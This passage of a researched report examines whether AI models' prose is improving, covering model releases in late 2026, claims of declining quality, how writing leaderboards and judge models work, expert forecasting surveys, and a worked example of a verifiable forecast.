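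Mowshowitz also quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that Fable had a "big model smell" he had not noticed before. Cherny was referring to how methodically Fable found and fixed software errors. His remark supports the guess about size, but it isn't evidence that a larger model writes better essays.

### The releases of November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to the technology site TecAdmin (2026). None of the three published a parameter count. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period and reported that it has 2.4 trillion parameters. Of these, 71 billion are active, about 1.4 times as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

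Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and said testers found it clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Mowshowitz repeats this in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but he still uses Opus 5.5 for editing and calls it "actively better" at it. Opus 5.5 also kept a lead on two benchmarks in which a judge assesses a finished piece of professional work. Anthropic recommends Opus for everyday use and Fable for ambitious technical projects, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

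Similarly, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, for demanding reasoning, coding and professional work, but GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and more efficient model, for "clear, natural writing". Such advice takes cost into account, so Terra may be good enough at writing without being better than Astra. Even so, neither company presents good prose as a reason to pay for its most powerful model.

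Google released three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 10 and 18 November, and has promoted them mainly with software. The projects in Google's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* include a seaplane simulator, a stained-glass block game and a meadow of 52,000 wildflowers, but no essays or stories, so they don't help in judging Gemini 4's prose.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, divided its users. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's documents "read less like AI" and contain less filler and fewer generic takeaways. Every's staff of 30, who test new models on their own work, called it "a real step back for writing", according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Other users quoted there found it readable, and one thought it much better at writing clearly than the leading Claude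 models. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

Every reported in its September review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, produced writing its team wanted to keep. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, also found that model's reports clearer and more concise, though its comment appeared in OpenAI's own launch announcement.

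Growth in compute can't plausibly explain such a change of opinion in eleven weeks. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute fivefold a year, it would have used about 1.4 times as much for the new model. According to the scaling laws, that increase would lower the excess loss by only about 5 percent, and should make the writing better, not worse. A change in post-training is a more likely cause, although Every's staff knew which model they were testing and may have relied on prompts that suited the older one.

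The default style of OpenAI's models varies between versions. OpenAI's developer guides, which Search Engine Journal compares in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, describe GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra as tending to use lists and tables, and GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct than earlier models. Developers can override these defaults with a sentence or two of instructions, so a style that readers dislike doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost ability.

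According to the guide for GPT-6.2, the model may also carry abbreviations and jargon from its own reasoning, or from other AI agents, into its final answer after a long task, where the user can't follow them. OpenAI suggests telling the model to write for someone who has not seen the earlier work. A model could thus become better at long technical projects but less pleasant to read.

### The claim that models are getting worse at writing

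In November 2026, people began to cite the startup investor Y Combinator for the claim that AI writing is getting worse. The claim comes from a paragraph by Y Combinator's Jared Friedman in *Requests for Startups*, the firm's list of ideas it would like founders to work on. Friedman writes that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at coding and mathematics, and that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He blames the reward signals used to train models for code, which he thinks flatten voice and style.

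Friedman offers no measurements and cites no study. He was also describing a gap in the market to people who might start a company to fill it, which gave him a reason to state the problem strongly.

Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, reprinted the paragraph on 16 November in a newsletter for writers and marketers. On a different question, the same issue reports that the company Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that newer ones used "I'd" in many more of their answers. That confirms a change in style but not a decline in quality, since an answer beginning "I'd start with the smaller room" may be more helpful than an impersonal list of options.

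Friedman's two explanations have more support than his claim of an overall decline. Altman has confirmed that OpenAI put coding ahead of writing at least once, with GPT-5.2, and the experiments on mode collapse show that preference training can narrow a model's style. Neither source shows that rewards for correct code cause the flattening. A developer could test this by training the same base model with and without the coding stage and having readers compare the prose.

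People may also remember the models of 2024 as better than they were. The experienced readers in Russell's study easily recognized GPT-4o's articles and often complained that machine-written articles were predictable.

As people use models more, they will notice the same habits more often, which could make the prose seem worse even if it stayed the same. The software developer Nolan Lawson, who spends much of his working day supervising coding agents, lists "load-bearing", "belt-and-suspenders" and "earns its keep" among the phrases that now creep into his own writing. If a model uses such a phrase in one answer out of 20, someone who reads five answers a week sees it about once a month, while someone who reads 100 a day sees it five times a day.

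A blind comparison of old and new models would settle much of this, but developers keep withdrawing the old ones. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. Researchers can still use open-weight models and texts saved from earlier experiments. For example, they could give the newest models the same assignments Russell's or Chakrabarty's group gave GPT-4o and have new readers compare the new texts with the saved ones.

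### Why practitioners think the prose is weak

Lambert and the journalist Jasmine Sun, who investigated the question for *The Atlantic*, blame training methods and business priorities rather than a lack of scale. Sun (2026) gives three reasons in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*: developers find good writing hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train for, they have more important commercial goals, and models lack experience of real life.

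Sun considers evaluation the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, because much current evaluation is crude. One person who rated writing for the data company Scale AI told her that the job involved counting exclamation marks to judge tone and grading fan fiction on its factual accuracy. As a better example, she describes a 2023 paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which literary agents, professors and students of creative writing helped write 14 criteria for short stories. One criterion is whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate, and another is whether it works on more than one level of meaning.

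The expert judges largely agreed when they applied these criteria, which suggests that a developer could train a model to meet them. None of the language models tested as judges in the paper had a positive correlation with the experts' assessments, although Sun adds that language models also judged the stories consistently. A developer would therefore need either many expert ratings or a judge model trained on such ratings.

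Lambert traces the problem first to the many goals that preference training has to balance, including helpfulness, clarity and honesty. Style is harder to measure than these, so it is easily neglected. Developers also aim for the average user, so they train away quirks that some readers would love and others would hate. People who produce training data are often paid per item, which gives them a small financial reason to avoid rich, complex answers that take longer to assess. Finally, developers teach models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing openly expresses an opinion.

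A larger pretraining run would not remove these causes. If raters reward text they can skim, a more capable model will learn to produce text that is even easier to skim. Lambert thinks GPT-5 Pro and other large models are more likely to write an occasional great sentence, but he says they don't sustain that quality.

The book experiment by Chakrabarty's group supports the emphasis on training, since fine-tuning GPT-4o was enough to reverse the experts' preference for human writers. It seems to be weaker evidence against Sun's point about experience. The fine-tuned model had no more experience of life than before, but its instructions specified what should happen in each passage, and experience probably matters most in deciding what is worth writing about.

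Both writers think developers could make models write better if they had a reason to. The writing of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models has been praised, which Lambert attributes to careful work on data or training. He doubts that any developer would give up performance in mathematics and coding for slightly better prose, because better prose would earn little money. He would not want literary prose for many of his own uses of AI. As agents do more of the work, people will never read most of the text that models write.

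Some people disagree that machine-written prose is getting worse or standing still. Their best evidence is Lawrence's repeated story test, in which human authors did better than ChatGPT the first time and worse two years later. But Lawrence tested only a few very short stories, and his results end in August 2025, before the releases that Friedman complains about.

The two sides are partly judging different qualities. OpenAI claims more direct documents with less filler, and satisfied users mention clarity. Friedman misses voice, and Lambert wants strong opinions. A model can become both clearer and blander, and then someone who needs a business memo will think it has improved while a reader of essays will think it has got worse.

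### How writing leaderboards work

Leaderboards seem to offer a more systematic record than reviews. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best known. As Willison (2025) explains, users enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and ranks models separately for creative writing.

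The gap between two Elo ratings gives the share of votes each model should win against the other. For a lead of d points, the expected share is:

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one model is rated 1,460 and another 1,400, the higher-rated model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−60/400)) of the votes between them, or about 58.5 percent. The other still wins more than two votes in five, so a reader who tries both a few times may well prefer the lower-rated one.

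| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed to confirm the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 30 | 54.3% | about 520 |
| 60 | 58.5% | about 130 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column gives the number of votes at which the lead equals the usual 95 percent margin of error. Small gains add up over several releases, so if each of five releases gained 60 points over the one before, the fifth would win about 85 percent of votes against the model that preceded the first.

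Elo ratings measure only relative strength. If every developer's models improved by the same amount, the gaps between their newest models would stay the same. A leaderboard also can't show how close models are to good human writers unless it includes human texts.

Several other leaderboards concentrate on writing, and they differ mainly in who judges.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Method |
|---|---|---|
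| Arena, creative writing | The public | Votes between two anonymous answers to the user's own prompt |
| Hemingway-bench | Experienced writers | Comparisons of models' texts |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Scores against a list of criteria, then comparisons of pairs |
| Mazur story benchmark, until August 2025 | A panel of language models | Scores from 0 to 10 |
| Mazur story benchmark, current version | Several language models | Comparisons of stories with the same required elements |

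#### Hurried voters

Lambert observes that most ChatGPT users want to take in information quickly, and Arena voters may too. Suppose careful readers would prefer model A's essays to model B's 70 percent of the time, a lead of 147 rating points. If half the voters barely read the essays and choose at random, A's share falls to 60 percent and its lead to 70 points.

The distortion is worse if hurried voters share a bias. If half the voters are in a hurry and 75 percent of them choose B because its headings make it look thorough, A receives only 47.5 percent of all votes. That puts A 17 rating points behind, even though careful readers preferred it by a wide margin. More votes would not correct this, because the bias affects new votes too. According to Lambert, many people on the OLMo team think that models with lower scores on Arena and on a similar automatic test suit their needs better.

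Surge AI's Hemingway-bench avoids the problem by using experienced writers. Surge sells human evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public votes aren't good enough. Experts also have preferences that ordinary readers don't share, as the book experiment showed.

#### Judge models

EQ-Bench is a group of benchmarks that began with emotional intelligence and now includes creative writing. CodeSOTA describes version 3 of the EQ-Bench writing test, in which each model responds three times to each of 32 prompts in areas such as humor, romance and spatial awareness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores the 96 texts against a list of criteria and then compares models' texts in pairs. The results go into Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty. Wide wins count for more than narrow ones. The test corrects for length, the order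 of the texts in each pair, wordiness and poetic nonsense.

In a May 2026 listing, LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* ranks xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking first among 13 models with 1,721.9 points, ahead of the ordinary version of Grok-4.1 with 1,708.6. On the Elo scale, this lead of about 13 points would mean winning 52 percent of comparisons, so the two versions are practically level. A Qwen3 model is third with 87.5, which is presumably a score on a list of criteria rather than an Elo rating. Plotting these numbers together would therefore not give a meaningful record of progress.

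The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also a model from early 2025. Its choices between pairs of Reddit stories matched human preferences 73 percent of the time, well above chance. But a developer who trained a model to score well with this judge would also be training it on the judge's mistakes. If new models write well in ways the judge can't recognize, their ratings won't rise.

#### Changed tests and changed models

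A long record of scores is useful only if the test stays the same. Lech Mazur's benchmark asks models to write a short story that includes ten assigned elements. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* preserves the final results of the original version, which had scored 50 models by August 2025. Mazur then replaced the scores out of 10 with ratings based on comparing pairs of stories, and Epoch warns that the old and new numbers can't be combined. The new method is probably better at separating strong models, since a judge that gives two stories 8 out of 10 may still prefer one of them. But the change interrupts the record just before GPT-5.2 and the models of 2026, the period when people disagree most about whether prose has improved.

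The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use. Meta first entered one version of Llama 4 on Arena, then released another that ranked lower. Willison quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as explaining in 2025 that the released model had not been tuned for the leaderboard at all. Post-training aimed at voters had raised the first version's ranking without a new pretraining run.

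Developers can even gain points without improving their models. Some companies have tested several unreleased versions on Arena and published only the best result. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points above the true value. A forecaster could easily mistake those 15 points for a small effect of scale.

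#### Sameness between texts

Most of these tests judge stories one at a time or in pairs from different models. Gwern points out in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that benchmarks that score each text in isolation don't measure or penalize mode collapse. A judge may give a model 8 out of 10 for a good story about a lighthouse keeper called Sarah. If the model then responds to the next 99 prompts with much the same story, its average is still 8, even though a person reading all 100 would soon tire of the repetition.

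Gwern thinks this helps explain why some users' favorite model isn't always at the top of benchmarks for creative tasks. A better test would collect ten stories from each model for the same prompt and have readers compare the whole sets. Each comparison would require about ten times as much reading, but readers could notice when a model reuses a plot or name, which they can't do from a single story.

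## Forecasts of machine writing and how they have fared

Before OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, people were already predicting when machines would write well. Some of the dates they predicted have passed, so we can check how accurate those predictions were.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers the same two questions about writing since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey. Grace and her colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Random subsets of the respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks.

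One task was to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades" and get past plagiarism detectors. The sample question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" The other task was to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...". The median estimate was 9.6 years for the essay (2026) and 33 years for the bestseller (2049). Only 42 researchers answered the essay question, and 27 answered the bestseller question.

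Each of these medians is the year in which the average of the researchers' forecasts reaches 50 percent, not the middle one of their individual guesses. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose one researcher is sure that AI will write a bestseller within 10 years, and another is sure that it will take at least 50. The average of their two curves stays at 50 percent for 40 years. If a third researcher's 50 percent date falls in that gap, it becomes the group's date. When experts disagree this much, a few answers can move the result by decades.

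AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent, and about 250 estimates for each task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to.

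The 2023 paper shows the dates for the two writing tasks only in a chart, but it lists the six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years. The bestseller isn't among them, so researchers expected it by about 2033, at least 16 years sooner than they had forecast in 2016. By contrast, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results had moved later. Some of these dates had to move because the fitted curves start at zero in the year of the survey and can't give a date in the past, even for a task that AI can already do.

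Much of the change in the forecast for the bestseller came between 2022 and 2023. Among researchers who gave a year for a fixed probability, the date moved about six years earlier (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years), the largest shift among the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The date for the essay moved about 1.2 years earlier, but the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

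The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this can't explain the shift, because researchers from the added venues gave forecasts for the bestseller that differed from the others' by only about 0.4 years. A likelier cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. If so, the experts revised their forecast after they had seen a model write, which makes the new date less impressive as a prediction.

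The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a set probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a set year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, adds that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to answer. The respondents also study machine learning, and few of them probably have much experience of what makes a novel sell.

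A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), shows how thin the evidence can be. In one group, only four researchers answered the question about the history essay. Their estimates of when AI would have an even chance of writing it ranged from 5 to 50 years away, with a median of 25. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so its results are hard to compare with the others in the series.

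AI Impacts has since surveyed 1,580 more researchers. The headline of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", but the announcement has no dates for the writing tasks.

### Which predictions have come true

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the magazine Asterisk graded the 2016 predictions. The table compares its verdicts on five language tasks with the dates the original paper implied.

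| Task | Date implied by the 2016 paper | Expected date, according to Asterisk | Year met, according to Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |
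| Write a bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | not met |

Machines completed the first three tasks about four years earlier than researchers had forecast. They completed the essay task three years before the forecast date given in the paper, but exactly on time according to the date in Asterisk. Both dates come from summaries of the same survey, so a judgment of the experts' accuracy can depend on which summary one reads.

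Whether AI met the essay target in 2023 depends on who grades the essay. GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 that year on the Advanced Placement exams in English language and literature. An ordinary history class is probably less demanding, so Asterisk's verdict that AI met the target is reasonable.

The condition about plagiarism detectors has also become ambiguous. In 2016 these detectors were programs that looked for copied passages, so a newly written essay would pass easily. Teachers now also use programs that look for machine-written text, and the best of these catch almost all ordinary chatbot prose. An essay could therefore meet the condition as researchers understood it in 2016 but fail a teacher's check for machine-written text today.

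The bestseller prediction is harder to judge because the list records sales rather than quality. A famous name or a large advertising budget can put a mediocre novel on it, and a very good one may never get there. The researchers also predicted only what a laboratory could do within a year if it tried, so the prediction could be correct even if no laboratory tries and no machine-written bestseller appears.

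The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which expert readers slightly preferred excerpts by a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on one author's books. Those excerpts were at most 450 words long and followed a detailed outline. A novel of 90,000 words is at least 200 times as long, and its author also has to invent the plot.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks panels of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, about AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions for a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of the longest software tasks on which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need to complete them.

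When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasters expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year, with a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Based on recent benchmark results, the Institute has concluded that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

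The same correction shouldn't be applied to prose, because a developer can't check a short story automatically the way it can check a program. A model's writing can also get worse while its developer concentrates on coding, as happened with GPT-5.2. An expert whose forecasts for software were far too cautious could therefore still be too optimistic about fiction.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was by 2040 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. Experts asked about "great prose" would also disagree about what they were predicting, whereas mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is correct.

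### Seabrook, Gwern and Altman

The journalist John Seabrook tried GPT-2 for a *New Yorker* article in 2019. Mind Matters' *Can Predictive Text Replace Writers?* quotes his most ambitious speculation, a "Joycean superauthor" that could write thrillers, biographies and political analysis in any style. He speculated that it would captivate readers so much that human authors would stop publishing.

Seabrook's prediction required a much later and more powerful version of GPT-2, working with a second system that let it reason about causes and tell truth from fiction. He gave no date, so the prediction can't yet be proved wrong. People still publish books, but his point about style has partly come true. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o could imitate many authors convincingly, although each author needed a separate version.

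Mind Matters fairly objected that Seabrook had assumed progress in writing would follow from progress in areas such as video games. The site predicted that his job was safe unless *The New Yorker* stopped valuing thought and insight, arguing that such models only rearrange their training text. This prediction is as hard to test as Seabrook's, because if the magazine published a machine-written article, anyone could say its standards had fallen.

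Gwern Branwen gained access to GPT-3 in June 2020, after spending a long time generating poetry with GPT-2. Gwern measured progress by how many poems it took to find one worth showing to other people. It took 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2, but about five, and sometimes only three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. This count measures usefulness to a writer better than a loss figure does, but it depends on the judgment of one enthusiastic reader who also wrote the prompts and knew which model had produced each poem.

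Gwern concluded from this experience and OpenAI's results that much larger models were affordable and that their abilities would probably keep growing. This general prediction has held up well, but it included no target for prose, and the mixed reception of GPT-4.5 shows that readers don't always prefer the larger model. Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race. That was wrong, since the cost of training the largest models has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

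Sun reports that Sam Altman, in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, guessed that even GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem". Sun contrasts this with Altman's prediction that AI would soon be fixing the climate and discovering all of physics. A chief executive has little commercial reason to talk down a future product, so the guess probably reflects real doubt.

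*How long until AI writes a great poem?*, in The Common Reader, quotes the interview at greater length and shows that Altman was more optimistic about the distant future. Cowen expected that within a year AI would write a poem as good as the median Pablo Neruda poem. He thought it would reach 8.8 on a scale of 1 to 10 within a few years but might never reach 10. Altman answered, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He meant that people would admire the technical achievement but care much less about a poem with no person behind it.

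Altman's guess about GPT-7 has no date and can't yet be tested. It also depends on a product name, which OpenAI can give to any model it likes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a higher number doesn't guarantee a larger training run.

Cowen's prediction was clearer, and the year it allowed ended in October 2026. To judge it, someone would have to choose a middling Neruda poem, decide whether to use the Spanish original or a translation, and find readers who don't recognize it. The result could depend on who the readers are. Non-experts preferred ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of ten famous poets to the real poems. By their standards, AI may have met the target before Cowen set it, but experts who dislike predictable verse might well disagree.

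Cowen and Altman also disagreed about how a developer could train a model to write a great poem. Cowen feared that a scoring guide would help a model write very good poems but hold it back from writing great ones, because a great poem may succeed in a way the guide doesn't cover. Altman replied that people who can't write such a poem may still recognize one, and that their judgments might be enough to train a model. The Common Reader points out that a poem's standing depends on its influence on later poets as well as on the judgments of critics and ordinary readers. A developer can't measure that influence before the next release.

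### Why extending a trend often fails

Forecasting readers' ratings by extending their past trend against training compute requires compute figures, which developers of closed models seldom publish. Suppose readers rate a new model 60 Elo points above the last one, and ratings rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the developer had doubled its compute for the new model, another fivefold increase would add about 140 points, and the next model would win 69 percent of comparisons with the new one. If the developer had used ten times as much compute, the same fivefold increase would add only 42 points, and the next model would win 56 percent. An outsider who doesn't know how much the compute grew can't choose between the two forecasts.

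A new training method can also break the trend. In the book experiment, experts rejected the excerpts produced by prompting, but fine-tuning GPT-4o reversed their preference with no change in the model's size. A forecaster who saw only the first result might have concluded that the models needed to be much larger.

Few tests of prose cover enough models to show the shape of the trend. In Lawrence's story contest, human authors first did better than ChatGPT, and two years later ChatGPT did better. A straight line through these two results predicts a large lead for the machine in 2027, but a curve that has already leveled off fits just as well and predicts almost no change. Hoffmann and colleagues, by comparison, based their scaling law on more than 400 training runs.

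Some measures of quality have an upper limit. The share of poems Gwern judged worth showing rose from roughly one in 75 to one in five, a 15-fold improvement. The next model can raise it at most fivefold, to 100%. A forecaster who extended the trend would predict a rate above 100%, and one who saw progress slow might wrongly conclude that the models had stopped improving. Gwern would have to raise the standard for a good poem to keep measuring progress, but then the old and new figures would no longer be comparable.

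A correct forecast of what developers could build may not predict what they will sell. The AI Impacts surveys told researchers to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to work on a task. That makes sense for estimating technical progress, but customers can only read the output of models that companies decide to train and release. A forecaster who correctly judged in 2025 that OpenAI could build a model that wrote better than GPT-4.5 would still have been wrong to expect GPT-5.2 to be that model.

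### A forecast that readers could check

A usable forecast has to name the judges, the texts, the threshold and the date before anyone sees the result. It also helps to choose a developer that publishes its methods and lets people download its models. DeepSeek-AI does both, so the following example uses its V4-Pro model as the baseline:

By 31 December 2027, DeepSeek-AI will release an open-weight successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro whose stories a panel of experts prefers to V4-Pro's in at least 60 percent of 1,000 blind comparisons.

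The panel could be the 28 expert writers from the book experiment, with named substitutes for anyone who drops out. The organizers would write 200 prompts for stories of about 1,000 words and give them to an independent person for safekeeping, so that no developer could train on them. Each model would write one story per prompt, and the organizers would use that story even if it was bad. Five panel members would compare the two stories for each prompt without knowing which model wrote which.

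A test with 1,000 judgments is less reliable when they cover fewer prompts, because readers often agree about which story is better. If 25 readers judged each of 40 prompts and always agreed, the test would effectively have only 40 results. A model whose true score was 55 percent would then have about a 32 percent chance of reaching the 60 percent threshold by luck. With 200 prompts and the same agreement, the chance would be about 9 percent.

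Each panel member would read about 36 pairs, or 70,000 words. This is enough to notice if a model keeps using the same names and endings, which a reader of one pair would miss. The judgments would cost about $17,000 at the book experiment's rate of $7.50 each, increased in proportion to the length of the text.

The forecaster then gives separate probabilities for a larger model trained in the same way and for a new method. In this example, the method counts as new if DeepSeek-AI's technical report describes a post-training stage aimed at prose, with human readers as judges. If DeepSeek-AI also increases compute, the release still belongs in the second row. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

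| What happens by the deadline | Probability | Chance of reaching 60 percent if it happens | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three times V4-Pro's training compute, with no new method for prose | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| A new method for prose, with any amount of compute | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Anything else, including no successor | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 25.5% |

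The chance in the first row is low because readers didn't clearly prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-4, even though GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run. The chance in the second row is higher because fine-tuning strongly changed experts' preferences in the book experiment. It is still below half because success at imitating an author may not carry over to original stories.

Keeping the rows separate makes the forecast easy to update. If DeepSeek-AI announced that it was training its next model on professional editors' judgments, the forecaster could move nearly all the probability to the second row, raising the total to about 40 percent. If the company announced only a larger training run, the total would fall to about 15 percent. A forecaster who had recorded only the total of 25.5 percent would have to guess how much to change it after either announcement.

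After the deadline, the forecaster can calculate the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 25.5 percent would score 0.07 if the model missed the threshold and 0.56 if it reached it. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 25.5 percent chance should happen about one time in four. So the organizers would need to run the same test on several developers' models and compare the average score with 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent.
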